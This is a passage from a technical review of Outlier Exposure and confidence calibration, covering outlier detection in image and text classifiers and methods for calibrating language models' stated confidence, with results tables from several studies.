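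With the best outlier score tested, F1 for a CIFAR-100 network rose from 57.0% to 59.2% on a mix with distant outliers, but only from 67.4% to 67.7% on a mix with close outliers. The thresholds were chosen to maximize F1 on the test data, so adding a second threshold could not have lowered F1.

In a stricter experiment, the thresholds were chosen with CIFAR-10 images as outliers and then tested on handwritten digits. F1 was 24.4% with confidence alone, 24.9% with the outlier score alone and 26.0% with both. When the thresholds were chosen on the digits instead, the outlier score alone reached 30.3%. Using both scores helped, but less than choosing a threshold suited to the actual outliers.

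### Familiar classes in new conditions

Training on outliers can also make a network less accurate on familiar objects that look different from the training images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compares two CIFAR-10 networks and reports that Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy under this kind of covariate shift by an average of more than 10% over three runs. The training outliers were shrunken photographs from 597 ImageNet classes (TIN-597), and the batch proportions and outlier loss weight were the usual ones.

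The shifted images came from the nine STL-10 classes that CIFAR-10 shares, from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, and from CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption. An STL-10 ship counts as a ship here, unlike in the calibration test that treated it as an outlier.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, found the same problem independently by adding Gaussian noise to test images. The table shows accuracy on these noisy images and the share of outliers accepted at the usual 95% threshold, both in percent. Each cell lists results for ordinary training, Outlier Exposure and the paper's method, Decoupled Uncertainty Learning, in that order.

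| Familiar data | Training outliers | Accuracy on noisy images | Outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Shrunken ImageNet | 87.4, 72.6, 88.0 | 42.0, 6.6, 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | 87.4, 80.5, 87.9 | 42.0, 11.6, 6.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Shrunken ImageNet | 56.0, 45.5, 56.3 | 74.6, 22.3, 12.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | 56.0, 46.3, 56.2 | 74.6, 26.9, 23.3 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Other 800 classes | 74.8, 74.8, 75.6 | 58.2, 53.6, 49.1 |

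Outlier Exposure changed accuracy on clean images by less than one point in every row, so a test on clean images would not have revealed the damage. On ImageNet it did no harm and brought little benefit.

Zhang and colleagues explain the conflict with a theorem. Let $L_{\text{out}}$ be the Outlier Exposure loss on the test outliers. If $d$ measures how different shifted images and outliers are for networks of this kind, then

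$$\text{cross-entropy on shifted images} \;\ge\; C - \sqrt{2\,(L_{\text{out}} - \log K)} - 2d,$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the data and the type of network. $L_{\text{out}}$ can't go below $\log K$, its value when every output on the outliers is uniform. As the outputs approach uniform, the lower limit on the shifted images' loss rises, and it rises furthermore when the outliers resemble those images.

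The theorem concerns cross-entropy, not accuracy. A network that gives the right class 0.12 and each of the other nine about 0.098 is correct despite its high loss. The ideal Outlier Exposure network never changes the predicted class, because mixing in a uniform distribution preserves the order of the class probabilities. The lost accuracy must come from how real networks learn. If the probabilities are 0.95 for one class and 0.0056 for each of the others, the logit gap is 5.1. At $w = 0.02$, the ideal gap shrinks to 0.18, so a small error in the logits can change the predicted class.

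A smaller weight on the outlier loss reduces the damage considerably. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight for a CIFAR-10 network:

| Weight of the outlier loss | Error on noisy images (%) | Outliers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 | 35.2 |
| 0.0005 | 13.6 | 8.4 |
| 0.005 | 15.5 | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | 18.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 18.5 | 5.6 |

The smallest weight gave about 90% of the improvement in detection with less than half of the loss in accuracy. The exact values are uncertain because the paper's main comparison implies a 12.7% error without outliers in what should be the same setting.

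Decoupled Uncertainty Learning avoids the accuracy loss by preserving the average class probabilities on outliers. The network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes both the class probabilities and how certain they are. Parameters of 5, 3 and 2 give the same average probabilities as 50, 30 and 20 (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), but with much more spread around them. Fine-tuning increases this spread on outliers and penalises any change in the average probabilities.

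This works well for detection but doesn't correct the confidence. An outlier that got a confidence of 0.9 before fine-tuning should still get about 0.9 afterwards, and only a user who also checks the spread will notice the problem. Outlier Exposure works through the class probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues added the same penalty to it, accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images recovered to 87.4%, but the share of accepted outliers rose from 6.6% to 29.6%.

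*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some covariate shifts, such as severe artefacts in medical images, make an input unfit for the model, which should flag it instead of classifying it. This is a good reason to lower confidence where accuracy is already poor, but it doesn't justify a training method that makes accuracy poor on images the network used to classify correctly.

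### Unsure between classes, or outside them all

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* also raises the broader objection that a classifier's uncertainty concerns which known class is right, whereas outlier detection is meant to determine whether the input came from a different distribution. A classifier can be confident about an outlier or unsure about a familiar kind of image. In one experiment, a small network trained on automobiles and trucks was as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks. In another, classifiers were unsure about ImageNet photographs that show objects from several known classes, and uncertainty scores separated these photographs from true outliers with an AUROC of only about 60%.

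The paper attributes part of the problem to the features. In its experiments, a linear classifier was trained on the features of both familiar images and outliers, which gave it information no real detector would have. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 model, its AUROC stayed more than 5 points short of perfect on difficult outliers. This limit applies to linear detectors that use those fixed features. It does not directly apply to Outlier Exposure, which changes the features.

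The objection is strongest against networks trained only on familiar data, because nothing in their training pushes them to give outliers even probabilities. Outlier Exposure trains the network to give outliers a uniform output, and with many classes this can differ from the output for an ambiguous familiar image. In the earlier ten-class example, the photograph halfway between a cat and a dog gets 0.5, 0.5 and eight zeros, while the input that may be a cat or an outlier gets 0.55 for "cat" and 0.05 for each other class. If at least one class is impossible for the familiar image, the smallest probability is $(1-w)/K$, so one can calculate $w$ from the output. In practice, such small probabilities may be too inaccurate for this.

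With two classes, an even mix of cat and dog and a photograph of an aeroplane both get 0.5 for each class, so the output does not distinguish them. This may not matter to a user who only wants to know whether to trust the answer, although confidence is still 50 points too high for the aeroplane, which is neither a cat nor a dog. A doctor would probably care about the difference, because a scan that could show either of two diseases calls for a different response from a scan of the wrong organ.

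An extra class for outliers removes this ambiguity, and the paper calls it the most natural fix. But it works only if the training outliers are representative of those the network meets in use. In the paper's test, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then correctly rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. The test is harsh because it used only two kinds of training outlier. In an experiment on outlier variety by Hendrycks and colleagues, detection kept improving up to about 30 outlier classes.

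### Calibrated confidence that cannot find mistakes

Confidence can be well calibrated without helping anyone find mistakes. Suppose two networks each classify 900 of 1,000 familiar images correctly. Network A gives every image a confidence of 0.90. Network B gives 800 images a confidence of 0.98 and gets 784 of them right. It gives the other 200 a confidence of 0.58 and gets 116 right. Both networks have an ECE of zero.

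| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC for right answers against mistakes | 50% | 86% |
| Accuracy after refusing the 200 least certain images | 90% | 98% |

Network A's confidence is the same for every image, so refusing 200 of them amounts to picking at random. Zhu and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, describe the difference with a decomposition that splits the expected loss into three parts:

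$$\text{loss} = \text{calibration error} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible uncertainty}.$$

Grouping loss is the extra loss from giving the same output to images with different true probabilities. If B's confidences are the true chances of a correct answer, A's squared-error loss of 0.090 consists of 0.026 of grouping loss and 0.064 of irreducible uncertainty, and B's loss is just the irreducible 0.064. ECE does not measure grouping loss or irreducible uncertainty.

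Temperature scaling barely affects grouping loss because it hardly changes the order of the confidences. For a CIFAR-100 ResNet, the AUROC for detecting mistakes was 85.0% before scaling and 84.7% after. A temperature fitted with outliers has the same limitation.

Some training methods that improve calibration make the ranking much worse. Label smoothing lowered the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet from 93.1% to 83.6%. This matters for the results of Roschewitz and colleagues, who found that label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation did well under shift, as judged by ECE and Brier score. But focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently, lowered the same network's AUROC by only 0.9 points and slightly raised that of ResNet-110.

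### Lower confidence can leave less to calibrate

Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) argued in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* that suppressing overconfidence during training can also interfere with later calibration. They trained networks with ordinary cross-entropy and with three methods that reduce confidence, then applied temperature scaling to each. The table gives ECE in percentage points before and after scaling.

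| Data | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Penalty on large logits | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.0 → 0.7 | 1.8 → 1.4 | 1.9 → 1.2 | 1.0 → 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.4 → 1.0 | 2.7 → 2.5 | 2.9 → 2.7 | 3.0 → 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.5 → 1.4 | 2.3 → 1.4 | 8.1 → 3.9 | 2.3 → 2.1 |
| Newsgroup posts | 20.8 → 3.1 | 5.9 → 5.2 | 13.3 → 2.7 | 3.8 → 3.8 |

Ordinary training had the worst calibration in every row before temperature scaling, and the best afterwards in every row except the newsgroup data, where the penalty on large logits did slightly better. Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each method to minimize ECE before scaling, so weaker settings might have left more miscalibration that temperature scaling could correct.

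If network B has two classes and is overconfident because its logits are twice as large as they should be, its confidences are 0.9996 and 0.66 instead of 0.98 and 0.58, and its ECE is 3.1 points. A temperature of 2 corrects both confidences exactly. Network A starts with an ECE of zero, but no later correction based only on its confidence can separate the easy images from the hard ones.

Wang and colleagues found signs of this loss in real networks. They used the point in training when a network began to classify an image correctly, and kept doing so, as a rough measure of the image's difficulty. After ordinary training, the largest logits covered a wide range and partly distinguished images learned early from those learned late. After training with label smoothing or the logit penalty, they covered a narrow range and did little to distinguish the two groups. They also tried a loss function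 that worsens overconfidence by giving more weight to examples the network is already sure of. After temperature scaling, networks trained this way had a lower ECE than those trained with cross-entropy on both CIFAR datasets, but not on SVHN.

Later work mostly supports the concern about ranking. Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021), in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement*, conclude that such methods mainly lower confidence on all answers, and that most of them make right and wrong answers harder to separate, even under natural shift. *h-calibration* (2025) adds that they also tend to reduce accuracy. The evidence on calibration after training is more mixed. Minderer and colleagues got the lowest ECE without label smoothing after fitting a temperature, but Roschewitz and colleagues found that the training loss hardly mattered after calibration. *Uncertainty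 quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that newer networks are often better calibrated from the start, so the overconfidence these methods suppress may be less of a problem now.

Wang and colleagues did not test training on outliers, which lowers confidence on familiar images only indirectly. Their argument may still apply, as the results of Augustin and colleagues suggest. Calibration on familiar CIFAR images was worse after Outlier Exposure, and a fitted temperature could not undo this.

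Searching for flat minima, weight settings where small changes barely affect the loss, can improve the ranking without suppressing confidence everywhere. Zhu and colleagues recommend this because it lowers confidence on mistakes while keeping it high on right answers. In the *OpenMix* experiments, the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet accepted 30.2% of its mistakes with standard training and 25.2% with flat minima. Adding OpenMix reduced this to 18.8%. Flat minima alone also cut the share of accepted outliers from 40.8% to 26.8%, still far above Outlier Exposure's 3.5%.

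## Text classifiers and language models

Outlier Exposure needs a fixed list of classes and a supply of inputs that fit none of them. A text classifier has both, so the method can use the same loss for text as for photographs. A language model that writes its own answers has no fixed list of classes, so the method applies much less directly.

### Wikipedia sentences as outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues trained three small recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. One sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics, another sorted questions into 50 types (the TREC dataset), and the third separated positive film reviews from negative ones (SST). They then fine-tuned each network for two more passes, using single Wikipedia sentences as outliers. The test outliers came from ten other sources, including emails, image captions and restaurant reviews.

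With the threshold set to catch 90% of outliers, the share of familiar texts wrongly flagged fell from 42.4% to 4.9% for newsgroup posts, from 43.5% to 0.8% for TREC and from 74.9% to 27.3% for film reviews. The exact source of outliers seems to matter little. Replacing Wikipedia with Project Gutenberg books changed the review classifier's AUROC from 89.3% to 90.1%. The calibration experiments used only images, so the text results concern only detection.

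Part of the film-review result is also questionable. The test outliers for that classifier include IMDB reviews, which are positive or negative like the familiar ones. Fine-tuning lowered the false alarm rate on the IMDB reviews from 83.1% to 32.6%. This counts as an improvement in the test, but a calibrated classifier should be confident about a clear IMDB review. The STL-10 ships caused the same problem for images.

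### Training a classifier to report missing evidence

Hu and Khan (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification*, trained text classifiers to distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence. In their example of a restaurant review classifier, a sentence that calls a restaurant bad but its food acceptable for the price contains conflicting evidence, while "Deep learning is data hungry" contains no evidence about a restaurant.

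Their network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each class instead of a logit. The probability of class $k$ is $e_k + 1$ divided by the sum of these values over all classes. The lack of evidence, which they call vacuity, is

$$\text{vacuity} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k}(e_k+1)}.$$

The vacuity is 0.02 with 49 units of evidence for each of two classes and 1 with no evidence. Each class has a probability of 0.5 in both cases.

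Training lowers vacuity on familiar text and raises it on Wikipedia sentences. Hu and Khan also tried sentences of random words, but these brought no improvement, much as plain noise does little to help classifiers with photographs of unknown objects. They got better results with altered versions of familiar texts, which they made by shifting the numbers that represent the words in the direction that raises the classification loss.

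The table gives false alarm rates in percent for BERT, a pretrained language model, averaged over five sources of outliers. The threshold is again set to catch 90% of the outliers.

| Familiar text | Ordinary | Temperature scaling | Outlier Exposure | Vacuity, both kinds of outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 19.5 | 17.9 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| TREC questions | 57.5 | 57.0 | 19.1 | 0.0 |
| Film reviews | 57.2 | 57.2 | 39.9 | 23.3 |

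Temperature scaling could not have helped on the film reviews, because with two classes it never changes how the examples rank by confidence. An evidence network was also trained without outliers and scored by the entropy of its probabilities instead of by vacuity. Its false alarm rates were between 61% and 75%, worse than ordinary BERT's on all three tasks.

Adding the altered texts made the biggest difference when IMDB reviews served as outliers for the film-review classifier, lowering the false alarm rate from 76.5% to 0.4%. The label "outlier" is least apt for these reviews because they fit the classifier's classes, yet the network had learned to treat most of them as lacking evidence.

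### Three kinds of confidence in a written answer

Hendrycks and colleagues also applied Outlier Exposure to small language models, which predict the next word or character of a text. They trained the models on Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, then fine-tuned them to give every possible next word or character equal probability on Wikipedia text. The false alarm rate fell from 48.5% to 1.0% for the word-level model, but only from 99.0% to 89.4% for the character-level one. This fine-tuning is fine for a detector but would ruin a chatbot, because a model that gives every word the same probability produces random text.

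A large language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and its softmax gives a probability to each token that could come next. These probabilities therefore depend on the wording as well as on the facts. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the capital of France as an example. If a model writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.2 and "The capital of France is Paris" with probability 0.2, its total probability of answering Paris is 0.9, even though no single wording has a probability above 0.5.

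A user wants to know the probability that a language model's answer is right. One can estimate it by sampling many answers and counting how often the most common meaning appears, or by training a separate output to predict correctness. The model can also state its confidence, for example by writing that it is 80% sure, but it generates that number as text, and the number may not match either estimate.

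Written reasoning widens the gap between a language model's confidence and its accuracy. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a model typically commits to an answer while reasoning, which inflates the token probabilities of the final answer. The average of those probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 36 points on questions like those in training.

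Question answering with language models has no exact equivalent of an outlier. The closest is an unanswerable question, since any definite answer to it is wrong and the right confidence is near zero. A question from an unfamiliar task usually does have a right answer, so the right confidence is the model's accuracy on such questions, as under covariate shift. Tuning on auxiliary tasks and testing on new ones is therefore only analogous to outlier tuning. The auxiliary questions have ordinary labels, and no loss pushes the output towards uniform. Unlike softmax confidence, a stated confidence or a predicted chance of being right can fall to zero, which removes one difficulty.

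### Training after pretraining

Nakkiran and colleagues tested language models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four question sets. They found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are often well calibrated over the meanings of their answers. This held reliably when the base models answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned in writing first. Models trained further to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated either.

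Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the pretraining loss. Suppose a model gives its favoured meaning a probability of 70% on questions where that meaning is right 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer would reduce the loss, and pretraining should produce such an easy improvement. But the model can make this adjustment only if it can predict, before writing the first token, how likely each meaning is, and long reasoning makes that hard. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement is possible, but the rest of the argument is a conjecture with experimental support.

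Poor calibration is sometimes easy to fix. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. The model's multiple-choice probabilities were far too extreme, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three tests.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning often gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, this way and asked it to state its confidence on six unfamiliar question sets. The trained model's average expected calibration error (ECE) was 46 points, compared with 40 for the base model.

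Fine-tuning on example answers has less predictable effects. Across 216 combinations of model, task and method, *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured confidence from token probabilities and from agreement between samples. Fine-tuning made calibration worse in 112 combinations and better in 104.

Moore (2026) tested 11 popular models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* and found them overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest. A correction that lowers confidence on every task would therefore worsen calibration on the easiest ones.

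### Early tests on new tasks

Kadavath and colleagues gave a 52-billion-parameter language model an extra output that predicts, from the question alone, whether the model will answer correctly. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were right as the label. They trained one version only on trivia questions from TriviaQA, and another on TriviaQA plus arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage.

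The table gives the AUROC for separating questions the model usually gets right from the rest. The Brier score here is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, so always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

| Test questions | Trivia only: AUROC (%) | Trivia only: Brier | Four tasks: AUROC (%) | Four tasks: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 86.4 | 0.151 | 87.3 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 92.8 | 0.194 | 98.7 | 0.042 |
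| LAMBADA | 60.6 | 0.431 | 85.3 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 68.7 | 0.164 | 88.1 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K maths problems | 62.4 | 0.200 | 75.2 | 0.121 |

The ranking learned from trivia partly carried over to other tasks, but the probabilities often did not. On LAMBADA, the predictions were so uniformly low that predicting 50% every time would have scored better. GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, is the only task that neither version trained on. More varied training helped there, just as more varied outliers help an image classifier. However, the predictions went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

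The same paper tested a textual version of the "none of these" class. Replacing one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above" lowered accuracy and worsened calibration, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, adapted temperature scaling to tasks without labels. A small network $\psi$ reads the language model's features $\phi(x_n)$ for each of $N$ questions and outputs a temperature. The new task gets the average:

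$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\psi(\phi(x_n)).$$

Each training step picked a labelled task, applied the average temperature for a batch of its questions, and adjusted $\psi$ to lower the cross-entropy loss. A mild penalty discouraged extreme temperatures. For free-form questions, the language model wrote an answer and then judged it with "yes" or "no", and the temperature applied only to that token.

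In one experiment with LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, a temperature predictor was trained on 56 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and tested on the one left out. The predicted temperatures reduced average ECE from 26.0 points to 7.8. A single temperature fitted on the other subjects reduced it to 11.9, and one fitted with the test subject's own labels reduced it to 6.2. The shared temperature achieved more than three quarters of the predictor's reduction, which suggests that the subjects were miscalibrated in similar ways. On the more varied BIG-bench tasks, the predicted temperature was not clearly better than a shared one for this model.

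The method needs unlabelled inputs from the new source, like Dong and colleagues' penalty for images, but it beat ordinary temperature scaling whenever fewer than about 30 labelled examples were available. A network $\psi$ trained on the 7-billion-parameter model also improved calibration in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions.

### Questions with the evidence removed

Damani and colleagues came closest to training on outliers. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which needs facts from two paragraphs. A third of the examples included both paragraphs, a third included only one, and a third included neither. Irrelevant paragraphs brought the total in each example to eight. The examples with missing paragraphs still differ from outliers, because the model may remember or guess the missing fact and have its answer scored as correct.

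Their reward adds a Brier term. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$c - (q-c)^2.$$

An answer with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.09 on average if its stated confidence is 0.3, and −0.4 if its stated confidence is 1. When the stated confidence equals the probability $p$ of being right, the average score is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so the most likely answer always has the highest average score. This would not hold with a logarithmic penalty, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with confidence 0.5, would average $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

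The table compares this reward with alternatives on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar sets of trivia, maths, science and common-sense questions. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Qwen2.5-7B | ECE on HotpotQA (points) | ECE on new sets (points) | AUROC on new sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53 | 40 | 54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 37 | 46 | 50 |
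| The same, with a linear probe | 10 | 38 | 53 |
| The same, with a second language model as judge | 7 | 24 | 58 |
| Reward with Brier term | 3 | 21 | 68 |

A linear probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, did well on HotpotQA but lost nearly all of its advantage on other datasets. Training with the Brier reward transferred best, but the error still rose sevenfold. The comparison has no model trained only on complete questions, so it doesn't show how much the missing paragraphs contributed. The new datasets also contain ordinary questions, so the experiment doesn't test transfer from one kind of unanswerable question to another, which would be the real counterpart of an outlier test.

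### Training on several kinds of question

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to state their confidence more accurately. They sampled several answers to each question, measured how often the most common one appeared, and looked up how accurate the model was at that level of agreement. They used that accuracy as the training target. When they trained on the raw agreement instead, errors of 23 to 40 points remained on familiar tasks, because the models often repeat wrong answers.

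GPT-4.1-mini was trained on a mix of exam questions, GSM8K and TriviaQA. On new questions from these sets, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 42–75 percentage points to 4–8. The 75-point error was on GSM8K. An error that large implies that the model got at most about a quarter of the problems right, presumably because it had to answer without written working. Part of the improvement therefore comes from an unusually bad starting point.

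On unfamiliar subjects, ECE fell from 23 points to 18 for medical questions and from 33 to 20 for legal ones. It rose from 10 to 18 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Perhaps training on tasks where the model was often wrong lowered its confidence too far on TruthfulQA. The average improvement was only 3 points, which is weak support for the paper's conclusion that the gains carry over reliably.

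Training a model to pick which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly did not make its stated confidence more accurate. Training on both skills worked best, with errors of 13 to 15 points on the three unfamiliar subjects.

### Teaching a model to state what a probe reads

The largest improvements on new question sets come from Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They trained a linear probe to predict correctness from the model's activations between its reasoning and its answer. Then they sampled 20 responses to each training question, replaced the confidence stated in each with the probe's score, and fine-tuned the base model on a selection of the edited responses. The finished model states its confidence without the probe.

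All the training questions came from TriviaQA. The table gives ECE in points for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA and averaged over three other sets of factual questions.

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | Three new sets |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 25.1 | 69.5 |
| Stated by the original model | 17.8 | 54.2 |
| Stated, then corrected by isotonic regression | 1.3 | 27.4 |
| Stated, trained on the share of right samples | 9.3 | 22.7 |
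| Stated, trained on each response's probe score | 2.4 | 11.3 |
| Stated, trained on the question's average probe score | 1.2 | 9.9 |
| The probe itself | 1.5 | 5.6 |

Isotonic regression failed here as it did with images. It corrected the model's confidence almost perfectly on TriviaQA, where the model was right 73% of the time, but left an error of 27 points on the new sets, where the model was right 26% of the time. A correction based only on the stated confidence cannot account for harder questions.

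Surprisingly, the probe's scores made better labels than the measured share of right answers, even though the measured share was a closer estimate of accuracy on the training questions. To test whether the ranking or the values explained this, Xi and colleagues built hybrid labels. Labels that combined the probe's ranking with the measured values gave an error of 14.5 points on the new sets, compared with 23.3 for labels that combined the probe's values with the measured ranking. The ranking therefore matters more, probably because the model can learn the probe's ranking from its own activations, whereas it has to memorise some of the variation in measured accuracy question by question.

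The advantage over the best rival, ConfTuner, is small. ConfTuner trains the stated confidence directly against correctness. It had an error of 12.5 points on the new datasets and separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, with an AUROC of 81.5% compared with 78.5%.

### How far the tuning carries

All the question sets in that experiment ask for short facts. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that probes did not transfer consistently between factual recall, logic and maths, though they did transfer between similar datasets. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports that gains from probes and separate judge models often disappear on unfamiliar code and factual questions.

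Some of the disagreement may arise because the probes read different layers. The probe that transferred badly for Damani and colleagues read the final layer. Xi and colleagues got the best transfer from layers about 60 to 65% of the way through the network, and worse results closer to the output. Earlier layers in image classifiers also hold information about unfamiliar inputs that the last layer lacks.

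The effect of a correction also depends on which dataset it was fitted on. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that corrections fitted on GSM8K improved calibration on GSMHard, a related set of maths problems, while corrections fitted on GSMHard generally worsened it on GSM8K. A correction learned where accuracy is low probably lowers confidence too much on easier problems, just as training with outliers does on familiar images.

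Training on varied tasks again seems to help. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trained a calibrator on several kinds of tasks for AI agents, then applied it to GAIA, a benchmark it had not been trained on. The best version had an ECE of 11.8 points, compared with 14.2 for the best calibrator trained directly on GAIA.

Confidence estimates can miss errors even on familiar kinds of question. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When it chose the same wrong answer every time, every source of confidence they checked averaged between 0.65 and 0.89, with the probe at 0.67. If a misconception and a fact produce much the same activations, a probe that reads those activations cannot tell them apart, just as no score can separate an outlier from a familiar image with the same features.
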